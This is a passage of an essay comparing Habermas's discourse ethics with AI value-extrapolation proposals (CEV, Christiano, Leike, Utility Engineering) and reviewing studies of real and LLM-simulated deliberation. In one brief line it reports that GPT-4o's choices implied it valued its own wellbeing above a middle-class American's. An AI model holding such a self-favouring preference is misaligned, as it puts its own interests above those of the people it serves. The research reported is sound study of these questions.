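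Mixed groups with moderators seem to behave differently. Luskin and colleagues looked for polarization in Manchester by following each of the twenty groups on five topics, which gives a hundred cases. If groups usually became more extreme, most of their averages should have moved away from the centre. Only 46 moved further from the midpoint of the scale, and 51 moved further from the average of all participants. Opinions within a group became more alike in 53 cases. All three counts are close to the 50 expected by chance. *Deliberative Distortions?* covers twenty-one deliberative polls and also finds no strong or regular polarization.

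This is reassuring about extremism, but it doesn't rule out path dependence, since groups could drift apart without any of them becoming extreme. The Manchester data allow a more direct check because the organizers assigned people to groups at random. One can compare people who began with similar opinions and knew similar amounts at the end, and see whether the other members' initial opinions affected their final ones.

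The figures suggest that, for a typical participant, who happened to be in the group made a real but modest difference to their final opinions. On the rights of suspects, people in a group that started 10 points higher on a 100-point scale ended about 4 points higher than they otherwise would have. On punishment, they ended nearly 3 points higher. Both effects only just stand out from chance, and the estimates for the other three topics are too uncertain to show an effect. All the groups shared a booklet and a set of experts, so an entirely separate event might have changed people's opinions in other ways.

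The New Haven experiment adds a little evidence about whether the order of discussion matters. Half the participants discussed the airport before tax sharing, and half did the reverse. On the question of local control, the group that discussed the airport first shifted by a total of about 0.31 towards sharing over the weekend, and the other group shifted by about 0.40. Both orders therefore led to roughly the same place on average. The averages are weak evidence about whether individuals would have ended up in the same place, and changing the order of two topics is a much smaller change than meeting different people.

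Anyone who expects ideal discussions to converge can fairly object that none of these events was ideal. *Deliberative Distortions?* treats deliberation as a matter of degree, with something like Habermas's ideal as an upper limit that nobody reaches. But if imperfect discussions can't show that ideal ones would diverge, they can't show that ideal ones would converge either.

### Agreeing about the question

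Deliberation may also bring people closer together by getting them to see the options in the same terms. Suppose three neighbours rank a plough, visits and alarm buttons. The first prefers them in that order. The second prefers visits, then alarm buttons, then the plough. The third prefers alarm buttons, then the plough, then visits. Two of the three prefer the plough to visits, two prefer visits to alarm buttons, and two prefer alarm buttons to the plough, so whichever option they choose, a majority would prefer another.

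This can't happen if their preferences are single-peaked. That means one can place the options along a line so that everyone has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it in either direction. For example, the neighbours' preferences would be single-peaked if they all saw the decision as a matter of how much to spend. Some would want to spend a lot and some a little, but nobody who wanted to spend a lot would prefer the cheapest option to the one in the middle.

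Real groups rarely fit this pattern perfectly, so researchers measure the largest share of people whose rankings fit on one line. In New Haven, that share rose from 52% to 80% on tax sharing, but only from 77% to 81% on the airport. By the changeover, it had risen by 21 percentage points among people who had discussed tax sharing and by 7 points among those who hadn't. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), Christian List and colleagues found the same tendency across several deliberative polls. The tendency was stronger on issues that had received less public attention and among people who had learned more.

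Single-peaked preferences would make it easier to combine many idealized wills, as Yudkowsky proposes, because a group that has them always has an option that no majority would swap for another. But agreeing on how the options line up doesn't determine which one people will prefer. On the Bloomfield jury, nine of the twelve rankings before the discussion fitted the obvious line from sealing the road to closing it, and ten did afterwards, yet nearly everyone's favourite changed.

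Separate groups may arrange their options along different lines. One set of neighbours might come to see their decision as being about money, and another as being about how much company people should give each other. Each group could have orderly preferences and still want different things. Farrar and colleagues allow that the line may differ between groups and over time. They also list several ways people might arrive at it, from working out a natural order for themselves to adopting the one politicians already use, though only some of these look like discovering what one wanted.

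### Opinions about policy and interpretations of need

Nearly all of these studies measured opinions about policy, such as whether to close a road, share taxes or send more burglars to prison. Habermas's claim is about how people understand their own needs, which can change without their policy opinions changing, and vice versa. The old man might turn against the plough because he learned what it cost, and still think of his need as he did before. Or he might keep voting for the plough after realizing that he likes it because the driver stops for a chat.

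The questionnaires would have missed most changes of the second kind. In Manchester, the organizers asked about people's underlying values only once, before the event, because they expected those values to change little. Revel and Pénigaud point out that participants in deliberative polls also choose from options that someone else has fixed in advance. If the old man had rated the plough from one to five on a form, his answers would have shown that his support had fallen, but not what he wanted instead.

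Farrar and colleagues mention two reasons why discussion might change opinions. People may work out more accurately which policies serve their existing values and interests, or they may redefine their interests and reweigh their values. The first explanation would suit a defender of extrapolation, and the second is close to Habermas's view. The New Haven results fit both, since either would move a tax-sharing score by 0.3.

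In *The Emancipatory Effect of Deliberation*, Niemeyer (2011) compared people's expressed preferences with their wider outlook on an issue in two case studies. He concluded that deliberation did less to change people's outlook than to bring their preferences back in line with it, after political campaigns had used powerful symbols to separate the two. On the Bloomfield jury, for instance, several jurors had believed that the road was ruining the coral reef, but stopped believing this when a scientist told them that researchers had found no such damage.

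If that holds generally, it is the strongest empirical support for the view that a person's will is mostly formed already. Information would clear away the distortions, and a helper could supply it without a meeting. But there are only two cases, and both concerned public issues. A person can have a settled outlook on rainforests and still be unsure what they need from their neighbours. Facts also probably change preferences more on public issues than on personal ones. The old man can learn from a booklet what a plough costs and that his neighbour dislikes the quiet days, but a booklet can't make visits ordinary good manners on his road.

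Testing Habermas's claim would therefore require a different kind of study. Researchers might bring together people who face a decision in their own lives, such as how to live when they can no longer drive, and ask them before and after separate discussions to describe in their own words what they need. The researchers would then have to decide when two differently worded needs are the same, which is much harder than comparing numbers on a scale.

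The Bloomfield jury did spend time interpreting needs, but mostly those of other people. Between 700 and 900 people lived at the far end of the track, and two community groups from the region refused to appear because they distrusted the process. One witness said that residents often drove south along the track in the dry season because shopping was cheaper there. The jurors suggested that the trip might not save money after fuel and repairs. One of them, who called himself Aswad, concluded that the locals took the coast road because they found it relaxing, and that this was no great reason to keep it open. He may have been right about their motives, but hardly any of them were there to confirm or dispute his account.

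## Proposals to model the discussion itself

If people form their wills by arguing with others, extrapolation could include the arguing. The helper on the rural road would try to work out what the old man would say at the meeting, what the others would answer, and what he would want by the end of the evening, rather than what he would want if he thought for longer by himself. The result is a modelled discourse, a prediction or simulation of a discussion that the people concerned have not held.

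Someone who replies this way accepts nearly everything Habermas said about how needs change, except that the discussion has to take place. Habermas himself relied on a similar idea decades before anyone suggested modeling the discussion by computer.

### Habermas's own hypothetical discussions

In the 1983 essay, (D) covers norms that meet "or could meet" with the approval of everyone affected. Habermas could hardly have omitted "or could meet", because nobody can discuss every norm with everyone it affects. But those words let a norm's validity depend on a discussion that may never happen, so somebody has to judge how it would have gone.

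In *Legitimation Crisis*, Habermas gave this job to the social theorist. He thought institutions survive partly because they suppress generalizable interests by keeping people from discussing them. For example, people on the rural road may always have assumed that each household clears its own snow, which suits the rich recluse because he owns a tractor. If nobody has ever asked whether they would all like some protection against being cut off, a survey of their present wishes might not reveal that interest.

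Habermas's theorist looks for such interests by comparing existing norms with the ones people would have adopted in free discussion, other things being equal. The theorist asks how the members of a society would have collectively interpreted their needs if they had settled the matter by discourse and known enough about the constraints on their society. This is surprisingly close to CEV. In both cases, somebody else works out what people would conclude if they knew more and talked things through.

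Habermas assumed that the interests people reveal in open conflict roughly match those they would express in discourse. Where there is no conflict, the theorist may imagine one that forces people to notice their interests and fight for them. The political scientist Claus Offe had listed other possible signs of suppressed interests, including gaps between a constitution's promises and actual practice, formal rules that exclude some demands, and differences between political systems. Habermas thought these signs meant little without a theory but could help test one. On the rural road, a theorist might notice that the residents' association promises mutual help and provides none, or that people on the next road have run a visiting rota for years.

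The theorist then carries out an advocatory discourse on behalf of the people concerned. Habermas called this a "representatively simulated discourse" between groups whose interests conflict or could conflict. His phrase also fairly describes several later proposals for AI.

It is unclear how much of Habermas's objection to Kant remains. Kant's lone reasoner imagines everyone's position. Habermas's theorist also imagines what people would say to one another, which is harder, but one person can still do it alone. If a theorist can do this for a whole society, a machine with a good model of each neighbour could presumably do it for one road. Asking how people would have interpreted their needs also seems to assume that there is an answer before they talk.

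Habermas's best answer is that the theorist's advocacy "can lead only to a hypothetical result". Only a practical discourse among the people concerned could confirm that result directly, though the theorist can find indirect support by correctly predicting what people will fight about. The theorist therefore has to go back to the road and say, "I think you would all like some protection against being cut off. Is that right?", whereas Kant's reasoner can act without asking.

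This convincingly limits what the theorist may do with the conclusion, but it doesn't show that the old man's will was open. A hypothesis that a discussion could confirm is usually true or false beforehand, which fits the epistemic claim better than the constitutive one. A defender of the constitutive claim could reply that the neighbours' answer both confirms the prediction and forms the will, as the bride's "yes" does at a wedding. This reply is coherent, but it goes beyond what Habermas said in 1973.

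Path dependence is a problem for Habermas's method too. If fair discussions could have led people to interpret their needs in several ways, there is no single set of norms to compare the existing ones with. He could use a weaker test that treats existing norms as suspect if no fair discussion would have led people to accept them. That might be enough to criticize the arrangement that suits the recluse, but it wouldn't determine what should replace it, and a machine that has to act needs that guidance too.

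### "Had grown up farther together"

In 2004 Yudkowsky included other people in CEV through the phrase "had grown up farther together". He didn't want the AI to extrapolate the person you would become if you made all your decisions alone in a padded cell. People predictably deal with one another, so leaving out those interactions would make the extrapolation less realistic and remove social influences that make people nicer. The process was to include moral argument, the ideas people pass on to each other, and everything else that changes their choices.

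The discussion that CEV models includes all of humanity, so it is wrong to object that CEV treats people as isolated. Yudkowsky left it to humanity's extrapolated volition to decide whether chimpanzees should join later. He considered extrapolating each individual separately, but thought that any mistake the programmers made about how the separate wills should interact would then be permanent. He also worried about infants. A six-month-old's mind contains no plan to become a human adult, so an AI that extrapolated only that mind might produce something very strange. Habermas would probably have agreed that other people have to help a child develop a will.

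Yudkowsky said little about how the modelled conversations would go. The AI may decide that some social influences aren't worth extrapolating, and it need not search out the most appealing trash-talk television show. This is a rule about which discussions count, and someone has to distinguish a corrupting influence from a rude person with a good point. The old man worked out what he wanted partly by arguing with the man who found the visits sentimental, though that man may have been unpleasant about it.

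If the modelled discussions reach different conclusions, the AI counts this as spread and leaves the question open. Yudkowsky was less concerned about differences caused by the programmers' choice of procedure. He thought that different reasonable starting definitions might all converge on one final procedure, or might each lead to a different one that is best by its own standard. The AI could check whether one of them stands out. If none did, he would accept any of them, as long as people ended up with a nice place to live. He pointed out that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window might affect the future just as much.

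It is awkward that the AI waits when people's wills are unpredictable under one procedure but doesn't have to wait when two procedures would give them different wills, even though the difference between procedures could be larger. Yudkowsky acknowledged the programmers' influence and wrote that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision".

Habermas might have liked one feature of CEV. If the AI predicts that people would not want a machine to predict them, the attempt is supposed to fail early and harmlessly. If the people it modeled were convinced followers of Habermas, the AI would presumably shut down and leave them to discuss the matter themselves.

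### One person with an unlimited computer

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI researcher Paul Christiano tried to define an idealized process of reflection mathematically. "Indirect normativity" is Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a goal by describing a process that would determine it. The proposal is now mostly of historical interest. Christiano didn't think it was an adequate solution to controlling AI, but offered it as the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

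Christiano's short summary and the comments below it, in *Formalizing value extrapolation*, explain the idea roughly like this:

1. The designers specify a mathematical model of one particular person's brain.
2. They define a hypothetical environment in which this emulated person has an unlimited computer and as much time as they need.
3. The emulated person works out what should be done, and the process eventually produces a number.
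4. The real AI acts so as to make that number as high as possible.

The AI only has to reason about what the emulated person would probably decide, and doesn't have to run the emulation. Similarly, people can be fairly sure that a decent friend would vote against torture without simulating the friend's brain.

Only one person takes part at the start. Christiano expected this person to create a pleasant place to work and perhaps a community to help with the work. Its members could be copies of the first person, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. Discourse is possible, but the first person decides whether to have it and whom to invite. A committee of copies of one person would be no better than Kant's lone reasoner at imagining other lives, and its members might find each other very persuasive.

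Several commenters doubted that the process would go well. One thought it might be chaotic, because the person's first decisions about their surroundings would affect all the later ones. The same commenter worried that someone with an unlimited computer would create an attractive companion and put the work off forever. Another compared the proposal to kidnapping somebody and keeping them in a box to answer a moral question, and said they might answer it wrongly out of spite. Christiano replied that the person would have better conditions than that, but agreed that their values might change. Just learning that they were in a hypothetical situation might change how much they think hypothetical people matter.

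The proposal has no rule for disagreement between runs because it defines only one run. If the model of the brain is deterministic, the definition has exactly one result, however chaotic the process that produces it. The person's idealized will is then determinate because the conditions are strict enough to allow only one discussion. If the designers had modelled the same brain a day later, after a bad night's sleep, they might have defined a different but equally determinate will.

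### Training a model on real deliberation

By 2023, language models could imitate people discussing a question, which made it much more practical to model discourse. In *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (March 2023), Jan Leike, who was then working on alignment at OpenAI, suggested using these models to simulate small deliberating groups on a large scale. He described this as a concrete step towards CEV.

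He was concerned with questions that chatbots face all the time, such as whether to refuse a racist joke or what to say about abortion. A representative group of citizens can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to convene, so nobody can hold a meeting about each of millions of such questions. Leike wanted real people to go on making the important decisions and saw the simulation as a cheap approximation for the rest. His procedure has four steps:

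1. Collect questions that involve values, especially controversial or borderline ones.
2. Hire people from varied backgrounds to discuss some of these questions, with an AI assistant to gather information, and record what they say and decide.
3. Train a language model to imitate each participant, given a description of that person's background.
4. For a new question, have copies of the model with different backgrounds hold a discussion, and combine the results.

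Each participant might write a page or two about the experiences and convictions that shaped their views. Leike preferred this to demographic labels, because people in the same demographic group often disagree. The simulated people would be better informed than most real people, and an AI mediator could help them understand each other. He also imagined a button that ChatGPT users could press to object to an answer. This would start a simulated discussion, which the user could read or join.

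Leike listed several ways to combine the results. The simulated people could debate until they reached a compromise, or they could vote. He was also interested in quadratic voting, where one vote on an issue takes one credit, two take four and three take nine. People who care a lot about an issue can cast more votes on it, but each extra vote takes more credits than the last. On the rural road, two neighbours might mildly prefer a plough and spend one credit each, while the old man spends nine on visits. Visits would win by three votes to two, but the plough would win an ordinary vote by two to one. The three people's wills are the same under both rules, so even a perfect model of the discussion would not settle which rule to use.

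A designer could also make the simulated people more willing to compromise than the real ones, as Leike noted, but the simulations would then be less faithful. The change would affect the old man's own will as well as the group's decision. If his simulated neighbours are unusually patient, he may never hear anyone call visits sentimental, and may never have to decide whether he agrees.

Leike suggested testing how robust a decision is by rerunning the discussion with people from other backgrounds and measuring how much the result changes. One could also try different ways of combining the results. These tests would check for path dependence, at least in the group's decision. The same runs could also show whether a particular simulated person ends up wanting different things depending on who else takes part.

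He saw a similar problem within a single discussion. Simulated people who know nothing about a topic will need help, and he did not know how to give it without pushing them onto one path that affects their final decision. Teaching them to think more critically might lead to better decisions, but he observed that education also tends to change people's values.

In CEV, the modelled people would keep developing their views. Leike meant his system to represent the values people hold today, so he proposed waiting until real people changed their minds and then recording new discussions. Moral progress would be slow, but it would come from actual discourse, so Habermas would have had less reason to object to this proposal than to CEV.

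Leike mentioned several drawbacks, including that most people would never take part, that no human would be responsible for a bad decision, and that simulating people changing their minds was technically hard. The technical objection applied to the language models of early 2023. The objection about participation doesn't depend on how good the models are, and *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues that language models cannot serve some democratic functions even in principle.

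### A simulated assembly

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues used a simulated citizens' assembly to train a language model. They had measured the preferences of existing models by repeatedly asking them to choose between two outcomes, and disliked some of the results. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers wanted to replace such preferences with those of an assembly.

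They started with 373 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and formed 15,932 questions, each comparing two of them. For each question, a language model played ten American citizens whose ages, jobs, incomes and other characteristics came from census data. The discussion lasted two turns. As the paper describes it, one randomly chosen citizen spoke in each turn, for one to three sentences, so at least eight of the ten said nothing before the vote. Each citizen then voted for one of the two outcomes.

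Mazeika and colleagues trained a second, smaller model to match the vote shares. If seven of the ten citizens chose the kayak, the model's target was a 70% probability of choosing it. On questions outside the training set, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 41.7% to 79.6%. The training clearly worked, but the citizens were simulated, so this figure doesn't show whether ten real Americans would have voted the same way.

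Recording vote shares is better than recording only the winner, because a six-to-four vote then has a different effect from a unanimous one. But the shares describe disagreement within one assembly, not what another assembly would have decided. If 60% of the population would choose the kayak, and ten randomly selected people vote independently, there is about a 63% chance of a majority for the kayak, a 20% chance of a tie and a 17% chance of a majority against it. The choice of speakers can add further variation, since any ten people allow a hundred possible sequences of two speakers, counting those in which the same person speaks twice, and the simulation follows only one.

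The researchers called their method preliminary and hoped that others would build more advanced assemblies. As it stands, it leaves almost no room for need interpretation, because the citizens have to choose between two outcomes that someone else has written. The old man on the rural road could have voted for or against the plough, but he couldn't have asked for somebody to look in on him.

### Choosing which discussions count

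The proposals differ in ways that matter for whether a person's will comes out as determinate:

| | Who takes part | What is idealized | How outcomes are combined | When runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | All of humanity | Knowledge, thinking, character and time spent growing up together | The AI looks for strongly shared wishes | It leaves options open |
| Christiano | One person and anyone they create | Time and computing power | The person or community settles on one result | There is only one run |
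| Leike | Simulated people with varied backgrounds | Information, reasoning and mutual understanding | Compromise or a vote | Designers rerun it with other people and compare |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Ten simulated citizens | Very little beyond hearing two short remarks | Vote shares become probabilities | Each question has one assembly |

A designer who fills in such a row also decides which discourses d are admissible in o(i, d), the will that person i would have after discourse d. So two designers could model everyone on the road perfectly and still disagree about whether the old man has a definite will.

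In the winter fund example, a designer who models the three neighbours meeting in one room finds that the old man always ends up with the same opinion. A designer who models chats at people's gates finds that his opinion depends on whom he meets first. Both predictions are correct, but the old man's will looks settled to the first designer because that designer left out the chats.

Habermas's rules of discourse don't settle which designer is right, since both arrangements could satisfy them. The rules don't specify who speaks first, how long people talk, or whether they all meet at once. A designer could try to justify one arrangement by its results, for example by arguing that people understand each other better in one room, but that argument would rely on a view about what good discussion is for.

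Another option is to ask the modelled people which kind of discussion they would prefer. CEV allows this, since it is meant to extrapolate people's wills as they would wish. But the designer must choose a procedure for asking them, and they may prefer whichever procedure they have just been through. This is Carlsmith's problem of using the best voting system to choose a voting system.

A designer can at least vary the choices and see what changes, as Leike suggested, but this tests only the choices the designer varies. If every simulated panel on the rural road gets its facts from the same AI assistant, and the assistant never mentions alarm buttons, the old man may ask for visits in all of a thousand runs.

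## How well AI models reproduce real deliberation

A modelled discourse helps with extrapolation only if it goes roughly as the real discussion would have. Researchers can check this by having language models play the participants in a deliberation that actually took place and comparing the two. The results so far are mostly poor, though better data and training might fix some of the failures.

### Six models and the South Korean public

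*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people simulated by six language models start with the opinions real people have, and whether they then change their minds because of what others say.

One study used 640 personas, which are descriptions of invented South Koreans for a model to play, each with an age, sex, education, region and life story. The personas chose between two positions on eight questions from national surveys, such as whether to help parents by promoting flexible work or by raising the cap on parental-leave pay. Nearly every persona that GPT-6-sol played chose flexible work, compared with 61% of real respondents.

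Over the eight questions, the models missed the survey results by an average of 23 to 31 percentage points. They also did poorly at predicting how groups differ. Where one group of real people favoured a position more than another group did, GPT-6-sol's personas leaned the same way in 49 of 110 comparisons and the opposite way in 51. Giving the personas life stories didn't help, since personas with only basic demographic details came just as close.

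The personas were also too similar to each other. On the original questionnaire, two GPT-6-sol personas of the same sex, age, education and region picked the same first and second choices almost half the time, while two real people matched in the same way did so 4 to 8% of the time. A helper who simulated the old man on the rural road this way would probably learn what the model associates with old men who live alone.

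### Debates and sealed monologues

Jang and colleagues then put the personas into groups of six, usually with three on each side. Each agent (a model playing one persona) spoke once in each of three rounds and could read everything said so far. After every round, each agent privately chose a position again. By the end, 41 to 50% of the agents had changed sides, depending on the model. Two other AI models rated the exchanges as respectful and increasingly responsive to earlier points.

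The researchers also ran the same agents through a "sealed monologue", in which each agent again spoke three times but saw only its own earlier remarks. Between 39 and 44% of agents still changed sides, and the final split was nearly the same as in the debates. For example, one question asked whether climate policy should put adapting to floods and heat ahead of expanding renewable energy. GPT-6-sol's debates ended with an average of 5.95 out of six agents in favour of adaptation, and its monologues with 6.00. For five of the six models, the average difference between debates and monologues across all questions was probably less than half an agent.

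So the exchange did little to determine where a group ended up, but it had some effect. On the one question that had divided GPT-6-sol's personas fairly evenly, whether to protect the environment through tougher penalties or voluntary effort, an average of 2.50 agents favoured penalties after debates and 1.95 after monologues. Individual agents' final answers also differed somewhat more often between a debate and a monologue than between two monologues.

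This control doesn't by itself show that the agents behaved unlike people. The Bloomfield jurors' attitudes changed more before their formal discussion than during it, and real Koreans might also reach similar conclusions alone and in groups. The agents' final opinions are more worrying. On six of seven questions, a room finished at about the same point whether its agents had all started on one side, all on the other, or evenly split. That point was on the side most of the personas had favoured in the survey, and on five questions the real public's opinion fell outside the range of the rooms' final opinions.

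### Influence or drift?

Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, offer a way to separate the influence of other speakers from a model's own leaning. In simplified form, an agent with opinion x, talking to one with opinion y, changes its opinion by

α(y − x) + β(b − x)

Here b is the opinion the model drifts towards on that topic, α is the strength of the other speaker's influence, and β is the strength of the drift.

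Suppose two agents play the neighbours who would put 0.2 and 0.8 of the winter fund into visits, and the model leans towards 0.5. The agents move to 0.35 and 0.65 if they influence each other and don't drift (α = 0.25, β = 0), but also if they ignore each other and drift towards 0.5 (α = 0, β = 0.5). Someone who saw only their positions couldn't tell which had happened.

Influence and drift give different results if both agents start on the same side of 0.5, say at 0.2 and 0.4. Influence brings them to 0.25 and 0.35, while drift moves both upwards, to 0.35 and 0.45. Jang and colleagues saw an extreme version of drift with a model called GPT-6-luna. Rooms whose six agents all wanted to spend money on improving school curricula ended with all six wanting to spend it on childcare. They can't have got there by averaging each other's opinions. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026)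 likewise found that agents from some model families left the range of opinions they had started with, and attributed this to a pull towards a position other than their initial one.

Brockers and colleagues used six models to simulate conversations between pairs of agents on twelve topics. Besides drift towards the model's own leaning, they accounted for other biases, such as a tendency to agree both that Bach is a greater composer than Stravinsky and that he isn't. In every model, the drift explained more of the changes in opinion than any other single factor. In the two most capable models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, the other speaker's influence tended to be stronger than the drift. That is mildly encouraging, but these two models also changed their opinions least, so the influence may have looked large mainly because the drift was small.

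In 2024, Amir Taubenfeld and colleagues found that simulated partisans drifted towards the underlying model's position whatever persona they had. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) uses a control without discussion and finds that agents lose their assigned opinions in different ways depending on the model.

This drift could mislead anyone testing whether a person's will depends on the discussion. If the model's leaning determines the result, rerunning the discussion with different participants, as Leike suggested, will hardly change it, and the old man will seem to have a determinate will. A different model might produce a different result that looks just as determinate.

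### The Shin-Kori reactors

Construction of two South Korean nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, stopped in July 2017 while a panel of citizens considered whether to finish them. According to Participedia, 478 people came to an orientation in September, received a 70-page sourcebook with arguments from both sides, and met for a final session on 13–15 October. Jung (2017) reported that 59.5% of the 471 who voted wanted construction to resume.

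Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from the records of real respondents to the first survey, chosen to match the panel's mix of initial opinion, sex and age. The agents read short summaries of both sides' arguments and debated in groups of six. The table shows the percentage who favored resuming construction among those who chose a side.

| | First survey | After information | After debate | After monologue |
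|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

All six models ended with a majority for halting construction, and their support for construction was 10 to 29 points below the real panel's. Guessing that the panel would stay at 57.0% would have been off by about 2 points. The agents did no better than this guess even when the researchers told them which side their real counterparts had first taken. Guessing no change would be much less accurate for a discussion that changed more minds, such as the one about tax sharing in New Haven. The models were better at ranking groups. Where real groups differed by more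 than 5 points in the first survey, each model identified the more supportive group in at least 17 of 21 comparisons.

The researchers also tested directly how agents respond to each other by showing each agent an argument against its position and varying only who had supposedly made it. Among GPT-6-sol's agents, 74.5% switched sides when no source was given, 18.1% when the argument supposedly came from another participant, and 92.6% when it supposedly came from the agent's own previous turn. An agent playing the old man might have discounted his neighbour's remark simply because a neighbour made it.

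The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Each agent had only five facts about its human counterpart: age, sex, province, occupation and party. The real session also included expert presentations, questions and moderators, while the agents had only three rounds of short remarks. But the gap was already there in the first survey, before the session, so the limits of the agents' session can't explain all of it.

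The real panel also changed more than its stable percentages show. In the first survey 35.8% of the panel were undecided, and by the end only 3.3% were. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming construction rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting it from about 28% to 39%. Some people may also have switched sides in opposite directions, leaving the totals unchanged. According to Jung, the commission's chairman said that many people in their twenties and thirties had changed their views. The organizers didn't release individual answers from the later surveys, so nobody can check whether an agent's answer changed when its real counterpart's did.

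Most of the panel voted to finish these two reactors, but 53.2% of the panel wanted South Korea to rely less on nuclear power, according to Power Magazine. A simulation could have predicted this two-way vote perfectly without showing that many people wanted both.

### Too much agreement

Comparisons with other real discussions have found similar problems. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, gave five models personas based on the participants in America in One Room, the 2019 deliberative poll. After the real event, participants' hostility towards the other party had fallen by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 10. After reading a balanced briefing, GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile and DeepSeek V3's hardly changed. Among the other three models' personas, hostility fell by five to seven times as much as it had among the real participants.

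Some difference was to be expected, because the personas only read a briefing while the humans also met one another. But when the researchers replaced the briefing with articles about pasta, gardening and chess, the personas of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash became less hostile by 0.75, more than three times the human change. With those articles as their only reading, the personas can hardly have been responding to political arguments.

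The best evidence about small groups comes from *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025), a collection of real discussions for testing simulated ones. It covers 2,788 Americans in 697 groups of four. Each participant privately rated a statement, such as "Euthanasia can be justified", from 1 to 6. They then wrote short posts, chatted with each of the other three in turn, and rated the statement again. The researchers had models play these people after giving them each person's demographic details, initial rating and reasons, and first post.

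The simulated groups came to agree much more than the human ones. Disagreement, measured by the standard deviation of a group's ratings (roughly their typical distance from the average), fell by 0.10 in the human groups and by 0.34 in groups played by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. One participant began and ended the discussion thinking that mainstream news was biased and owned by billionaires. The simulated version of this participant announced "a change of heart" and finished at the opposite end of the scale.

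Chuang and colleagues also found that the model moved too strongly towards its partners' opinions. This seems to conflict with the finding that the Korean agents discounted their peers, but the winter-fund example suggests how both could be true. When two agents start on opposite sides of a model's leaning, drifting towards that leaning brings them closer together. The models may also be too accommodating in general. In an experiment with 266 people, *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) found that people who debated a chatbot hardly changed their opinions, while the chatbot moved towards theirs.

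### What better data can do

Training on real discussions helped a good deal. After Chuang and colleagues trained Llama on their human conversations, disagreement in its groups fell by 0.06, close to the human figure, compared with 0.34 without that training. The trained model also did better on people and topics it had not seen. It played the critic of mainstream news much more faithfully, ending with the opinion that person had started with. It still made errors about how individuals changed their minds.

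An experiment at Google DeepMind had even more favourable results. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) used a procedure in which a few British participants write opinions on a political question, an AI mediator drafts a joint statement, the participants criticize it, and the mediator revises it. The researchers trained models to write the criticisms on the participants' behalf. When the models' criticisms replaced those of everyone in a group, the participants' predicted agreement with the final statement fell little or not at all.

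This shows that a stand-in can sometimes be good enough for a particular purpose without copying a person exactly. But while a model predicted agreement, real people had written the opinions. One participant worried that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people abroad, and the stand-in made the same point. The participant's own criticism began by noting that they had said this earlier, so the stand-in could have taken the point from the opinion it had read, without working out how that person would respond to something new.

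Richer information about each person would probably also improve the starting opinions. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, simulated more than 1,000 Americans using two-hour interviews. According to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), the simulations matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeats 80% of their answers, a simulation at that level would get 68% right. Even without interviews, the system in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time on kinds of survey it had seen in training.

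It is less clear what stronger models would add. GPT-6-sol came no closer to the Korean surveys than the much older GPT-4.1-mini. But Jang and colleagues ran all their agents with extended reasoning switched off, and a model that reasons at length about a particular person might do better. Interviews, training and perhaps better models therefore seem able to largely solve the problems of starting opinions and excessive agreement. Drift may be harder to fix. When Brockers and colleagues trained a model on messages expressing particular opinions about climate change, its leaning moved towards those opinions but did not disappear.

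### From policy debates to needs

A simulation that reproduced every discussion in *DEBATE* might still fail to reproduce the kind of change that Habermas described. The discussions lasted under half an hour, and the groups' opinions converged only slightly. A model could do well on them largely by learning that people seldom change much, and would then fail to predict a large change like the old man's.

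Errors can also build up. Over three rounds in *DEBATE*, the models did worse when they continued from their own earlier messages than when they continued from what people had written. Yudkowsky imagined extrapolating how people's opinions would develop over fifty years of growing up together. In that time, a small mistake about one conversation could change whom somebody talks to next and what they talk about.

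Like the questionnaires in deliberative polls, these tests fix the options in advance, so they provide little evidence of whether a model can come up with the right new description of a need. Training on longer discussions could help, but it would require records of people describing their needs in their own words over months or years, which are much rarer than opinion surveys. Researchers could check a forecast for a given person only against that person's later conversations.

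## Whether an accurate model could speak for people

Suppose researchers solve all these problems, and the helper on the rural road has a model that forecasts conversations without error. It predicts that the old man would end any fair discussion by asking for visits. The epistemic claim and the path-dependence claim are then both false of him. The constitutive claim could still be true, because he hasn't yet formed that will in an actual discussion.

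### Agreeing is something people do

Predicting that people would agree to something doesn't mean they have agreed to it. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that someone who says "I promise" is normally making a promise, not describing one. Nobody else can make that promise for them by predicting it. Suppose the model predicts that everyone on the road would agree to a visiting rota, and the helper pins one up without holding the meeting. A neighbour who ignores her turn may be unkind, but she hasn't broken a promise, because she never made one.

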